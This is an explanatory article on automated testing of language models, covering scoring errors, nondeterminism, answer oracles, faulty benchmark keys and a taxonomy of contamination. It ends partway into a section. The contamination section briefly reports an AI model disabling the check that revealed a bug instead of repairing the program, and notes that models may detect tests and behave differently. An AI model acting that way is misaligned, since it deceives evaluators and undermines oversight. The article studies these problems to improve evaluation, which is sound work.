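# Automated testing of large language models: benchmark contamination and the limits of test generation

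## What an automated test of a language model consists of

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gets its abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, and nobody can tell what it can do by inspecting the finished program, so developers and outside researchers test it. They give it questions or tasks, and a computer checks whether its answers are correct. Each question or task, together with the means of scoring the answer, is called an item. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

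The practice is much older than language models. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates it to the pattern recognition research of the late 1950s. Researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, use the training set however they like, and rank their models on the test set. According to statistical theory, the test set should be locked away, but practitioners put it on the internet for anyone to download. In Hardt's view, this worked even though it shouldn't have. It depended on someone having the correct answers and on the models not having been trained on the test set.

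### One item, taken apart

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems for training and testing models. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to give the total.

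The input is the text of the problem, usually with an instruction about how to lay out the answer. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. Here it is a reference answer, 72, but for other items it might be a set of program tests, a consistency rule or a judge. The scoring rule turns the model's output and the oracle's result into a mark, which here is 1 if the model's final number is 72 and 0 otherwise.

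The model returns a paragraph of working, and a program has to find the answer in it. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists the patterns that its extraction program tries on GSM8K, in order: a number after four hash signs, a number in a typeset box, a number after the words "the answer is", and otherwise the last standalone number in the reply. If a reply matched none of the first three patterns and ended with "she sold 72 clips, including the 24 in May", the program would extract 24 and mark the reply wrong, even though the model had given the correct answer, 72.

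Mistakes of this kind can be large. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, but almost the whole gap came from errors in the test rather than from mathematical skill carrying over badly between languages. The standard scoring script deleted every comma and read a full stop as a decimal point. Many of the French answers used the two the other way round, so a correct "2.000", meaning two thousand, was read as 2. Reading the numbers properly raised GPT-5's French score by about ten points. Correcting faulty questions, many of them mistranslated, added another 8.4, for a final score of 98.4%.

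*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured the same problem across 36 models and 15 tasks. It compared pattern-matching scores with those from a large judge model whose verdicts agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-form mathematics, Llama-3 70B failed to produce a readable final answer on more than 60% of items, and pattern matching lowered its score by about 30 points. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking for reasons largely unrelated to its knowledge.

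Following a format is a skill, but not the one an arithmetic benchmark is meant to measure. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show how ability, task and metric are connected. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The score can also overstate the model's ability. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning, and a rule that checks only the number gives them full marks.

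### The four jobs of a test generator

A machine that writes test items must produce inputs, supply correct answers, reject invalid items and control difficulty. In GSM8K, people did all four. Paid writers composed the problems and avoided reusing one template with new names and numbers. Other contractors then solved each problem from scratch, and it was kept only if their answer matched the writer's. This check both confirmed answers and removed bad questions. The designers aimed for problems that took two to eight steps and that a bright middle school student could solve.

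Even with people doing the work, some bad items got through. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had errors serious enough to break them. Peter and colleagues later reworded 22 of their 250 English problems (8.8%) that were wrong or ambiguous, including one that called for a length of time without specifying minutes. The two figures are compatible because Peter and colleagues applied a stricter standard. But a few percent of bad items matters a great deal once models get nearly everything else right, because the models' remaining mistakes are then mixed up with the benchmark's errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that wrong reference answers had hidden real failures, including some on elementary word problems.

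Difficulty also depends on which model takes the test. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by an extrapolation they themselves called naive, that a model trained by their basic method would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than fifty thousand times the size of the largest model they used. Four years later GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, solved 96.4% of the English problems in MGSM. A generator that produced items of fixed difficulty would have been useful for a few years at most.

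### Why ordinary software testing carries over badly

Software engineers also generate tests automatically, and for some programs this is easy. The complete specification of a sorting function is that its output must contain the same elements as the input, in sorted order. A test program can run the function on any number of random lists and check each result without a precomputed answer.

No specification gives the correct response of a language model to every request. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prompt is both an input and part of what determines how the system behaves. The inputs are open-ended text, so nobody can list them all or define their boundaries, and a slight rewording can reverse the model's answer. Many different outputs may also be acceptable. Thousands of different programs could satisfy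 a request for a commented program that reads a certain file, so comparing the output with one stored answer is useless. Testers call the difficulty of deciding which outputs are correct the oracle problem.

The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, partly by design. Models normally pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies differed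 because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and occasionally this changes which of two closely ranked tokens comes out as more probable. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 replies matched, but the new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test.

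A different phrase for Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but in longer tasks an early difference can lead the model to take a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. Which figure best describes the agent's ability depends on how it is used. The 52.9% might matter more to a programmer who can check the results and try again, and the 15.5% to someone who leaves the agent unattended.

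Dobslaw and colleagues propose judging repeated runs of a test together, using a rule that fits the requirement. If the output must follow a data format, one violation in any run should fail the test, but if the output should be polite, it may be enough for a majority of replies to be polite.

### How test material gets into a model

Unlike a sorting function, a language model may well have been trained on its own tests, because test material can enter at each of the several stages of training.

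In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks also appear, often with their answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses written by people or other models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, warn that these examples may resemble the tasks in a benchmark. Sometimes the resemblance is deliberate. GSM8K, for example, comes with 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, as *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) reports. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Problems with answers that a computer can check are useful for this, and benchmarks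 are a ready source of them.

The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. An item written after that date can't have been in the training data, provided the date covers all three stages of training and not just pretraining. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether older items were included, because many developers keep their training data secret. Researchers call it contamination when a model gets information relevant to the answers other than through the ability being tested. Hardt compares it to an exam in which the weaker student has prepared better and scores higher.

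A static benchmark keeps the same items year after year, which gives them time to spread into training data. A dynamic benchmark replaces or regenerates its items, which limits this exposure but makes it harder to compare models tested in different years, since one year's items may be easier.

### A score is an estimate

Suppose that no item has leaked and that the scoring is perfect. The score is still only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that its makers could have used. What people want to know is how the model would do on that whole population. If it answers a fraction p of n items correctly, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

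SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

When two models are compared, both scores are uncertain. If two models scoring near 80% each took a different set of 500 questions, one would need to lead by about 5 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. If they took the same questions, an analyst can compare their answers question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so some of the random variation cancels out. As a rule of thumb, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, takes the standard error of the difference in this case to be about the same as that of a single score. The necessary lead is then about 3.5 points. A two-point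 lead on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better, even if the test is clean.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but often they aren't. The 2,500 questions Miller counts in MGSM are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. Allowing for this raised the standard error in his data from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and a similar correction tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

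Averaging over repeated runs can remove the variation in the model's own answers, but not the variation that comes from the choice of test items. For the agent that solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points between its runs. The choice of tasks accounts for the remaining variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which more runs would not reduce. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

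Chance matters most when scores are close together near the maximum. On the corrected English problems of MGSM, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all score 99.6%, or one wrong answer in 250. This is called saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That count depends on the paper's saturation index, which deliberately treats a test of n items as if it had only √n.

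### What the scores decide

People still act on benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes a 1987 speech recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA. The most advanced AI systems did no better on it than plain statistical methods, and this result helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, helped end the shortage.

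On Hardt's account, benchmarks in the ImageNet years were useful for ranking models. A model's accuracy on one set of images was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the order of the models stayed much the same. Rankings of language models are less certain, because each model has trained on different and mostly unknown text. They have also become more important. Executives now quote their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers may run benchmarks regularly while building a model, and Akhtar and colleagues note that the results guide deployment decisions and inform policy and regulation.

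Developers also use tests to look for dangerous behaviour before they release a model. In these tests, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. A model that has seen the test items may look safer than it is. A scoring rule that misses correct answers can have the same effect by making a dangerous skill look absent.

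## Why correct answers are hard to generate automatically

A computer can generate test inputs much faster than anyone can determine the correct outputs, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses a simple example throughout: a program that reports whether a given year is a leap year. A tester can run the program on every year from 1600 to 3000 in a fraction of a second, but still needs a source for the correct answers, such as the fact that 1900 was not a leap year because years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400.

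Software testers struggled with this problem long before language models, and Barr and colleagues surveyed their workarounds in 2014. A common workaround is to run the existing program, record its output, and use that as the expected output in later tests. This is called a regression oracle. It catches later changes in behaviour, but it records any existing fault as correct.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what could be cited to defend an oracle's verdict if someone challenged it. Two checks can look identical when one rests on a written specification and the other on a model's guess. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, which used models to test ordinary software, the verdict was not based on a specification. The same question applies to tests of language models themselves. These tests use five main kinds of oracle: reference answers, executable tests, agreement between systems,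 metamorphic relations and judge models.

### Reference answers and executable tests

Scoring against a reference answer misses any correct answer that the question's author didn't think of. *A²Search* (2025) gives a rough, model-based estimate that such answers exist for 7.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 19.7% of those in MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts.

Good reference answers also take a lot of expert time. The contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematical questions, had to write out a solution to every question they submitted. The solutions were not used in scoring, only to make the contributors check their reasoning, and several found a mistake and changed their answer. The other contributors and a language model then reviewed the questions, and the authors rechecked every question that no model had solved.

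Executable tests are the usual oracle for programming tasks. The scorer runs the model's program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, regardless of how the program is written. The tests miss any fault that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Someone also has to set up a working environment for the code and write the expected output for each input, which still requires knowing the correct answer (the oracle problem).

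Having a model write tests from existing code is easy, but it treats whatever the code does as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when that code is faulty. They took 145 past changes to three large Python projects, planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they would have flagged a repair as an error. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one case the planted fault made a function's default call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. These results are partly due to the procedure, common in such tools, of having the model revise each test until it passed on the code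 it had been given.

### Agreement between systems

Differential testing requires no stored answer. The tester gives the same input to several systems and treats any disagreement as a possible error. This requires one run per system and misses every error that all the systems share.

If models made their mistakes independently, a unanimous answer would almost certainly be right. Suppose three models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. All three would choose the same wrong option on 0.2³ × 1/9 of the questions, or about 0.09%.

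The errors of real models are far from independent. On four-option questions, two models that picked wrong options at random would agree on a third of the questions that both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often than that, and that more accurate models overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes did not reliably identify which one.

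Agreement between systems is still useful evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for selecting answers by consensus, and uses a simple probability model to show that consensus becomes more accurate as the systems' errors become less correlated. In the same model, the error rate cannot fall below the probability that every system gives the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect those cases.

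### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. If a tester changes Natalia's name to Priya in the problem about her clips (48 sold in April and half as many in May), the total should stay the same. Writing f(x) for the model's answer to problem x, and r(x) for the problem with the names replaced, the relation is

f(r(x)) = f(x)

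Changing the name in the problem from Natalia to Priya should not change the answer, and a tester can check this without knowing that the answer is 72. If the model answers 72 for Natalia and 70 for Priya, at least one answer is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Suppose that a model always misreads "half as many" as "twice as many". It answers 48 + 96 = 144 for both Natalia and Priya, so it passes. It also passes a second relation, that doubling the April figure should double the total, because its answer goes from 144 to 96 + 192 = 288. Checking that ten more clips in April add 15 to the total would catch the mistake, since this model would add 30. But a tester who knows that the increase should be 15 has already worked out that the total is one and a half times the April figure, and so has solved the problem. Relations that can be written without solving the problem check only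 whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, and a model that makes the same mistake every time passes them.

The cost is at least two runs per item, plus the human work of finding relations and making sure they hold. Renaming would be unsafe in a problem about the number of letters in Natalia's name, or if two characters ended up with the same name. Chance also gets in the way. A model that solves a problem in 90% of independent attempts will give one right and one wrong answer to the same unchanged question 18% of the time. A tester therefore has to repeat the original question too before blaming the new name. (Researchers also build whole benchmarks out of altered maths problems, but there they calculate the new answers.)

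### A model as judge

A judge model classifies outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. It can grade essays, advice and other open-ended responses that no stored answer or test program could cover. It requires one more model call per response, and people must check a sample of its grades.

Mughal and Bilal point out that the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but gives no reason to trust it. The judge might be applying a written specification, a person's criteria, or only what it learned in training. A judge with a reference answer mainly has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which models do well. Without one, it has to solve the problem itself and may make the same mistake as the model it is judging.

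A consistent judge can still misgrade answers if the reference answer is wrong. In *Theoria* (2026), a Claude model and a GPT-based one graded 185 answers to difficult exam questions and agreed on 184. Such close agreement shows that the two graders applied the same standard, but not that the answer key was right.

### Inputs are easier to write than expected outputs

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NEXUS*, looked at which part of a test a model gets wrong. They asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write unit tests from the written descriptions of functions in seven programming benchmarks. Each test paired an input with the output the function should return. The researchers then classified each fault in the tests by hand as a bad input or a wrong expected output.

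Huang and colleagues give a full breakdown of faulty tests for six benchmarks, and wrong expected outputs made up 79.7% to 91.4% of them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 88.9% of the faulty tests had wrong expected outputs and 11.1% had invalid inputs. This makes sense because almost any list of numbers is a valid input for a function that takes a list, but to give the correct output, the model has to work through the whole calculation without running any code. The paper gives percentages without counts, though, so 88.9% could mean as few as eight out of nine faulty tests.

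These figures also don't measure how often the model was wrong overall. In a separate experiment with fixed inputs, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct expected output 72% of the time on HumanEval but only 14% on ULT, a harder benchmark made for test generation. The larger GPT-4.1-mini was correct 80% of the time on HumanEval and 20% on ULT. Nexus, the researchers' own system, has four agents with different roles debate each expected output. A model then writes a candidate version of the function, runs the tests against it, and revises the tests that fail. Nexus raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy to 94% on HumanEval and 23% on ULT.

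The error rates of a small 2025 model are a poor guide to those of 2026 models, and the 80% to 91% share seems to depend on the task. A model has few other ways to fail on short exercises but many in large codebases. In *XREPOTEST* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote tests for existing projects in five programming languages. Wrong logic or wrong expected results spoiled 9% to 47% of the tests, depending on the model, the language and how much context it received. Calls to functions that didn't exist spoiled 12% to 60%.

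In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had models write oracles from requirements alone. They took ten real bugs from a Java library, described the intended behaviour in plain language, and asked five open models to turn each description into a checking program. Average agreement with an oracle they built by hand ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Every model handled a rule about time zones, but none did well on one that depended on counting decimal digits. Ma and Eistv call the study a pilot, and most of the models were already old.

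Evidence from newer models is mixed. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found critical flaws in 10.3% of a sample of tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had written for one software project, and in 3.7% of those by Opus 4.6 and later. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models did a much harder task, writing complete test suites from a specification. The correct human implementation passed only 30% of GPT-5.6's suites and 56% of Claude Fable 5's. One bad test is enough to make a correct implementation fail a suite, so the share of individual tests that were correct may have been much higher. If 97% of tests are correct and errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests is free of errors only 54% of the time.

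The suites were also run on wrong implementations of the same request, and Fable 5's suites rejected 13% of them, with a 95% interval of 1% to 29%. This figure comes from seven code repositories, all of them ones where Fable 5 had produced a wrong implementation. The low rate may therefore be another case of the shared-error problem, with Fable 5 misreading the specification in the same way when it wrote the program and when it wrote the tests.

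### Four ways an item can be faulty

Let C be the set of correct answers to a question and A the set of answers that the oracle accepts. In a sound item, C and A are the same. They can differ in four ways.

- The answer key is incorrect, so A contains a wrong answer and leaves out the right one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a key in the MMLU exam according to which blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise.
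- The question is ambiguous, so nobody can say what C is. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found an econometrics question about an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in the question, and law questions that assume US law without mentioning it.
- The test is too strict, so A contains only part of C. In GSM8K, Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. Truong and colleagues found that the grader accepted $7 and rejected $7.00.
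- The test is too lenient, so A contains wrong answers as well as right ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the audit in *The Metanym Game* (2026) found six questionable credits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the reply never stated a final answer. Counting only explicit final answers lowered the model's score from 80.8% to 77.3%.

Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests make good models look worse, while overly lenient tests make bad models look better. Ambiguous questions mostly favor models that happen to interpret them as their author did. A wrong key needs a new answer and an ambiguous question needs rewriting, but changing the scoring program may be enough to fix a test that is too strict or too lenient.

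The most common fault varies by benchmark. Truong and colleagues had a model review the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored by the public leaderboard HELM, and people checked the model's verdicts. About 30 questions were invalid, 28 of them because of grading problems. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar problem on ST-VQA, a benchmark of short questions about text in images. A judge model accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scorer had marked wrong.

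Ambiguity was the main problem with the medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. Among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 objections held up after this review. In 39 of these cases the question was ambiguous or flawed, and in 15 it had a second, equally defensible answer. Only four keys were plainly wrong, and two were out of date.

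### How many answer keys are wrong

The best estimates of benchmark error rates come from checking a random sample by hand. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and more than 9% of the sampled questions had errors. Weighting by subject size lowers the estimate for the whole benchmark to 6.49%. The rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and around 30% had a wrong answer key. Error rates can be far higher where the reference answers are more complicated, as in BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 random BIRD tasks and found errors in 68, or 34%. At least 47 of the 68 remained after the benchmark's makers published an update.

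How often reference answers are wrong also depends on the type of question. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) used models to check 4,308 English items with fixed answers and found wrong reference answers in 5.1% of them. The rate was 0.1% in a set of reasoning puzzles, 2.8% in TriviaQA, and 13.4% in Web Questions, where many answers are loosely specified or change over time.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard expert questions. It confirmed 668 items as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so the total doesn't mean that nearly half of the answer keys were wrong. Still, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.4% to 43.3%, and most of the other models gained 7 to 10 points. Part of that gain could be circular,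 because the expert reviewers also consulted answers from frontier models when deciding which items needed repair.

Checking thousands of expert questions by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with those where models contradict the answer key. This finds errors quickly, but it can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, a limit that *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges for its own corrections. A contradiction also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious GPQA questions: one probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and one listed the same wrong option twice.

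Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more discriminating signal. Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale. An answer key is suspect if stronger models match it less often than weaker ones, since the reverse is true of an ordinary hard question. GPT-5.4 judged the labels wrong on 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, out of about 19,000. Many of the errors came from older benchmarks. Benchmark makers often build new tests from existing ones, and mistakes in GSM8K had been copied into later benchmarks along with the questions.

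### How wrong keys cap the score

If a share w of a benchmark's items have a wrong answer key, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − w. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that wrong keys limit the practically achievable score on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam benchmark, to about 96%, so w is about 4%. On MMLU the cap would be 93.5% if all of the estimated errors were wrong keys, but some are only unclear questions, so the real cap is higher.

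For a model that truly answers a share p of the questions correctly, the expected score is

S = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)wg

where g is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. (This assumes that the wrong keys fall on questions of ordinary difficulty.) With w at 5%, g at one third and p at 99%, the score is 94.1%. Of the 5.9 points that the model loses, almost five are for correct answers.

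Wrong keys distort comparisons between models less if they affect all the models alike. By the same formula, a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores 90.3%, so the gap between the two models shrinks only from 4 points to 3.7. Rankings can still change when many questions are flawed. On the virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first when Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors. But only 43 of the 100 questions were left, and the models in first and fifth place were one correct answer apart.

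A model can beat the cap only by giving wrong answers that match wrong keys. If 4% of the keys are wrong and a model scores 98%, it must have matched at least half of the wrong keys. It might have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or the key might have been in its training data. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the published answers, though a model can also match the key on an unclear question without having memorised the answer.

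## What counts as benchmark contamination

Contamination occurs when information relevant to the answers reaches a model by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether an item is contaminated therefore depends on the purpose of the test. For example, a model may have read an encyclopedia article that names the capital of Mongolia. Recalling the article is legitimate on a test of geographical knowledge, but on a test of whether the model can deduce a capital from clues, it lets the model answer without deducing anything.

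Researchers use the word loosely, and several other problems get mixed up with it. They need different remedies, so it's worth separating them.

### Problems that resemble contamination

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce it. Memorisation often accompanies contamination, but each can occur without the other. Memorising the multiplication table doesn't contaminate an arithmetic test, and a model can benefit from training on a reworded test item without being able to reproduce any of it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues raised a fairly small model's benchmark scores to GPT-4's level by training it on rephrased test items.

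Developers can overfit to a benchmark through repeated use, even if none of its items leak into the training data, by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores highest. Suppose 20 versions would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. On a 500-item test, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, treats repeated querying as a form of evaluation contamination, since information about the test set reaches the model through the scores. Searching the training data for test items would not detect this. The remedy is to limit how often developers can use the test, or to give them a new one.

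Developers also train models on the type of task in a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that the company trained the model on the public problems of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The model then scored 94% on the benchmark's private problems. This is practice rather than contamination, because nobody leaked the private problems. A careful developer also checks that the practice material doesn't contain the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

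In grader gaming, a model gets a high mark without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a model that was supposed to repair a program but instead disabled the check that revealed the fault. Angulo and colleagues classify a model's action as contamination if it changes the information the model has about the answer, and as grader gaming if it changes how the scorer treats an answer. In the second case, the scorer needs repair.

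Weak tests are a separate problem from contamination. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a new programming task can have tests that accept wrong programs, and that a task whose solution was in the training data can have excellent tests. Labeling both problems "invalid" would hide which remedy the benchmark needs.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, which is a serious problem for safety tests in particular. Angulo and colleagues do not count this as contamination, because recognising a test does not by itself give the model the answers.

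### Five routes to the answer

Earlier classifications of contamination sorted cases by severity or by the form of the overlap between training text and test item, which is useful for people building a detector. Angulo and colleagues instead sort cases by the precaution that fails, to help readers who know which precautions an evaluator took and want to know what could still have gone wrong.

One classification of contamination first separates cases by when the model receives the information. Information received in training can concern the test item itself, the material used to write it, the event that later settled the answer, or the whole population of similar items. Information received during the test is called "acquired", whatever the channel.

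| Type | What reaches the model | Precaution that fails | Precaution that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | Publishing the items and filtering only for exact copies | Keeping the items out of training |
| Derivative | The item's source document | Keeping the items private | Tracking sources; questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The later outcome | Tracking sources, which all predate the outcome | Questions still unresolved at the training cutoff |
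| Distributional | The general pattern | Writing new items after the cutoff | Altering or regenerating items without changing the ability they require |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Every control on training data | Isolating the test, cleaning its environment, reading the transcripts |

Keeping a test set private addresses only direct contamination, although it is often treated as a complete solution. A private item can still have a public source, a known outcome or a familiar pattern, and an agent may find the answer during the test.

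### Four hard cases and a stray fact

Suppose that a web page contains a French translation of the problem about Natalia's clips, with the answer, and that a model trained on the page is later tested on the English original. A filter that compares strings of words would find almost no overlap. Angulo and colleagues count exposure as direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. This case qualifies because the translator needed to see the original problem. Likewise, a model trained on the English originals of the MGSM problems has had direct exposure to the translations. Its score on the Swahili version is still some evidence of how well it understands Swahili, but much weaker evidence of its ability to do arithmetic.

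A hospital team might write a question based on a published report about a patient with a rare genetic disorder. Even if the question never leaves the team's computers, the model may have been trained on the report, which contains the answer. This is derivative contamination if the team claims to test diagnosis, since the model may name the right gene only because it recalls the report. It is not contamination if the team claims to test knowledge of the medical literature, because recalling published reports is part of that knowledge. Angulo and colleagues recommend questions whose answer no single document states. In a sample disclosure form for a clinical genomics benchmark, they mark derivative contamination as uncontrolled because the items come from public case reports.

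A forecasting question can become contaminated even if it is private and every document its author consulted predates the outcome. Suppose a question written in January asks who will win an election in June. A model with training data up to March has to forecast the result, but one with data up to September can recall it, so the question is temporally contaminated for that model. Training cutoffs are also less definite than they look. Anthropic reports that the public web data for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025, but gives no end date for the data from contractors, other companies and consenting users. A model's training cutoff hardly matters if it can search the web in July, because it can look up the result.

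The last kind, which Angulo and colleagues call distributional contamination, can affect even a new problem. Suppose someone writes a problem this morning in which Priya sells stickers to 36 classmates in May and a third as many in June, and the model has to give the total. The problem has no earlier copy, source document or later outcome. But a model will have trained on many problems in which a second quantity is a fraction of the first, and it may reach the answer by following that template.

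Some cases fit the scheme badly. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports a search of a huge collection of training tables for material that would help with benchmark tables. One task could be solved by knowing which day of the week a date fell on. A search for a sample date, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday" produced 844 matches, all in unrelated tables. The training data contained the answer as a calendar fact, although neither the benchmark item nor its source document had leaked. This would be acceptable in a test of factual knowledge, but it undermines a claim that the model can reason about tables.

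### Whether a familiar pattern is contamination

Distributional contamination is the contested member of the five, because it looks so much like learning.

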